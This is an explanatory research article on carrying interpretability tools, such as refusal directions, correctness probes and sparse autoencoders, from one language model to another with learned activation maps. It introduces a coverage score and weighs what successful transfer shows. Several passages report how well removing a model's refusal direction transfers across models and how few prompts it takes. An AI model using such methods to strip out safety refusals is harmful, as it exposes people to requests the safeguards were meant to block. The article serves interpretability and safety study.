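Removing refusal was harder than adding it. When Armstrong and colleagues took a direction from one layer and deleted it from every layer, task prompts raised recovery only from 71% to 82%. Recovery reached 101% when they fitted a separate map and direction for each layer. Results from Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, also suggest that pairing single layers works less well than combining several. Across 42 pairs of models, their best maps built each target layer from a band of neighbouring source layers.

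Armstrong and colleagues tested only transformers, so their study doesn't show whether a transformer's direction would work in Mamba, which researchers have steered with its own directions. The study also doesn't cover sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Chen and colleagues transferred whole SAEs between models of the same family, and these performed clearly worse than SAEs trained on the target model. The transferred SAEs were still good starting points for training, reducing the compute needed by 30 to 50% in one pair of models.

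### The coverage score

A map can translate a direction only if its training data vary along that direction. For example, if every prompt is a school mathematics problem, the source model's activations hardly vary along the direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, so the regression cannot learn the corresponding direction in the target model. The penalty λ then shrinks that part of the map towards zero.

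Armstrong and colleagues turned this into a score. Let s be the variation of the source's training activations along one axis, measured as the sum of their squared distances from the average. Ridge regression keeps this fraction of a direction's component along the axis:

kept fraction = s / (s + λ)

The coverage score c is the length of what remains of the direction divided by its original length.

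Take a source with two dimensions, where the data have a variation of 99 along the first axis and 0 along the second, and let λ be 1. The kept fractions are 99/100 = 0.99 and 0/1 = 0. If the tool is the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, what remains is

(0.6 · 0.99, 0.8 · 0) = (0.594, 0)

and the score is 0.59. Suppose the target happens to use the same coordinates as the source, so that a perfect map would leave the direction unchanged. The carried direction then points along the first axis, about 53 degrees away from the right one. Rescaling it to full length doesn't help, because the second component is gone.

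Now we add a few task prompts that vary along the second axis, so that axis now has a variation of 9. The second kept fraction becomes 0.9, which leaves (0.594, 0.72), and the score rises to 0.93. The carried direction is now less than 3 degrees off.

Armstrong and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the target's activations are a linear function of the source's, apart from random noise, the angle θ between the expected carried and native directions satisfies

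sin θ ≤ κ √(1 − c²)

where κ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. It is large when the true correspondence shrinks the tool's direction much more than others.

The data used to fit the map need to resemble the text the tool is applied to, and sharing a subject may not be enough. The ordinary questions included 600 from ARC, but the correctness direction recovered only 16% on ARC. That direction is applied to a question followed by a possible answer, while the map was fitted on questions alone.

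Coverage also explains an earlier failure. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Thinking in Different Spaces*, fitted maps on TruthfulQA and tested them on school mathematics. The average R² was −3.83, far worse than always predicting the average activation. They concluded that verbal and mathematical reasoning occupy separate regions of activation space and that each needs its own map. But in the later study, a single map fitted on all nine domains did almost as well as maps specialised in one domain, with an average R² of 0.47 compared with 0.48. When one domain was left out of the fitting data, R² on that domain fell to −0.62. The original maps failed because they were extrapolating, and one map could have covered both subjects.

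### What the score can warn of

A developer can compute the score without labels from the target model, and so can check it before using a tool transferred from another model. For refusal, maps with a score of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, and maps with a score below 0.8 recovered 4%. A low score is therefore a good reason to collect more prompts before relying on the tool.

A score threshold that is safe for one tool may not suit another. Maps fitted on ordinary questions averaged a score of 0.88 for refusal and recovered 54%, while maps fitted with task prompts had a lower score for ARC, 0.83, but recovered 88%. The score is also no help in choosing a source, because among pairs whose maps were all fitted on ordinary questions, it was unrelated to how well refusal transferred (a correlation of −0.05).

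A more serious problem is that the score depends almost entirely on the source model. The target's activations affect it only through the choice of λ. The score could be close to 1 even if the target had no usable refusal direction, or had one that corresponded nonlinearly to the source's. Armstrong and colleagues found that a nonlinear map increased R² by only about 0.05 for their own models, so the linear assumption seems reasonable there. A developer with a new model would have to check it again.

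One way to check a translation between models is to replace the target model's activations with translated ones on ordinary prompts and measure how much its predictions change, using the KL divergence. Choosing the source model with the smallest change for each target raised average refusal recovery from 54% to 67%. Choosing the best source for each target in hindsight would have given 80%.

Neither check determines how strongly to steer or at which layer. Armstrong and colleagues set both using the target model's native direction, but a developer who needs a direction from another model may not have a native one. Steering halfway through the network was suitable for most models, but in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model the native direction had no effect there and worked only three-quarters of the way through.

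An accurate map between models also reproduces a tool's faults. A refusal direction computed in Phi-3-mini itself from rescaled activations fails to remove refusal, and the model still refuses 81% of harmful prompts. Adding task prompts made the directions carried over from other models match this faulty direction more closely, and recovery fell to between 4% and 13%. Similarly, a truth probe that had learned to detect compliance instead would presumably still detect compliance in the new model.

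### Shared mechanism or shared information?

Armstrong and colleagues used the refusal direction to change behaviour, and take its transfer as evidence that the mechanism corresponds across models. Transferring the direction saves no labelling, because the added prompts are already labelled as harmful or harmless. A direction built in the target model from the same 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts recovered 97%.

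The correctness direction and the sentiment probe were used only to read activations. Transferring them is useful when the target model has no labelled data. The best direction built in the target model from unlabelled answers to 200 ARC questions recovered −14%, compared with 88% for the transferred direction. The successful transfer shows that both models contain corresponding information about which answer is right, but not that either model uses it to answer.

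The evidence for a shared refusal mechanism is weaker than it looks. When the map's training data includes task prompts, it learns to turn the source's activations on harmful prompts into the target's, and likewise for harmless prompts. It therefore turns the difference between the two groups in the source into the difference between them in the target, which is the target's own refusal direction. This requires the source to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, but not to refuse the harmful ones. Mistral-7B rarely refuses, yet it served as a source for all ten targets, and with the full set of task prompts every run from every source recovered at least 67%.

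The 54% from ordinary questions is better evidence of a deeper correspondence between the models, because nobody chose those prompts to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. But the correspondence could be in how the models represent harm, not in how they turn that representation into a refusal.

Research on model stitching, which feeds one network's translated activations into the later layers of another, has run into the same problem. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, joined distant layers of small image networks and still got high accuracy. They suspected that the translation was producing different activations that happened to give similar results. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) points out that a stitch can use directions in the first network that have no effect on that network's behaviour.

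*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gives a reason to expect limits on transfer, particularly for reasoning tasks. It compared 16 language models on 800 problems and found that their activations were most alike on problems where their reasoning failed. Information the models shared often had little influence on their answers, and their activations became much less similar once they began to write. Armstrong and colleagues built all their tools from activations at the end of text that the model had read, not written. To show that two models share a mechanism, researchers would also have to compare which components produce the direction in each model and which later components use it.
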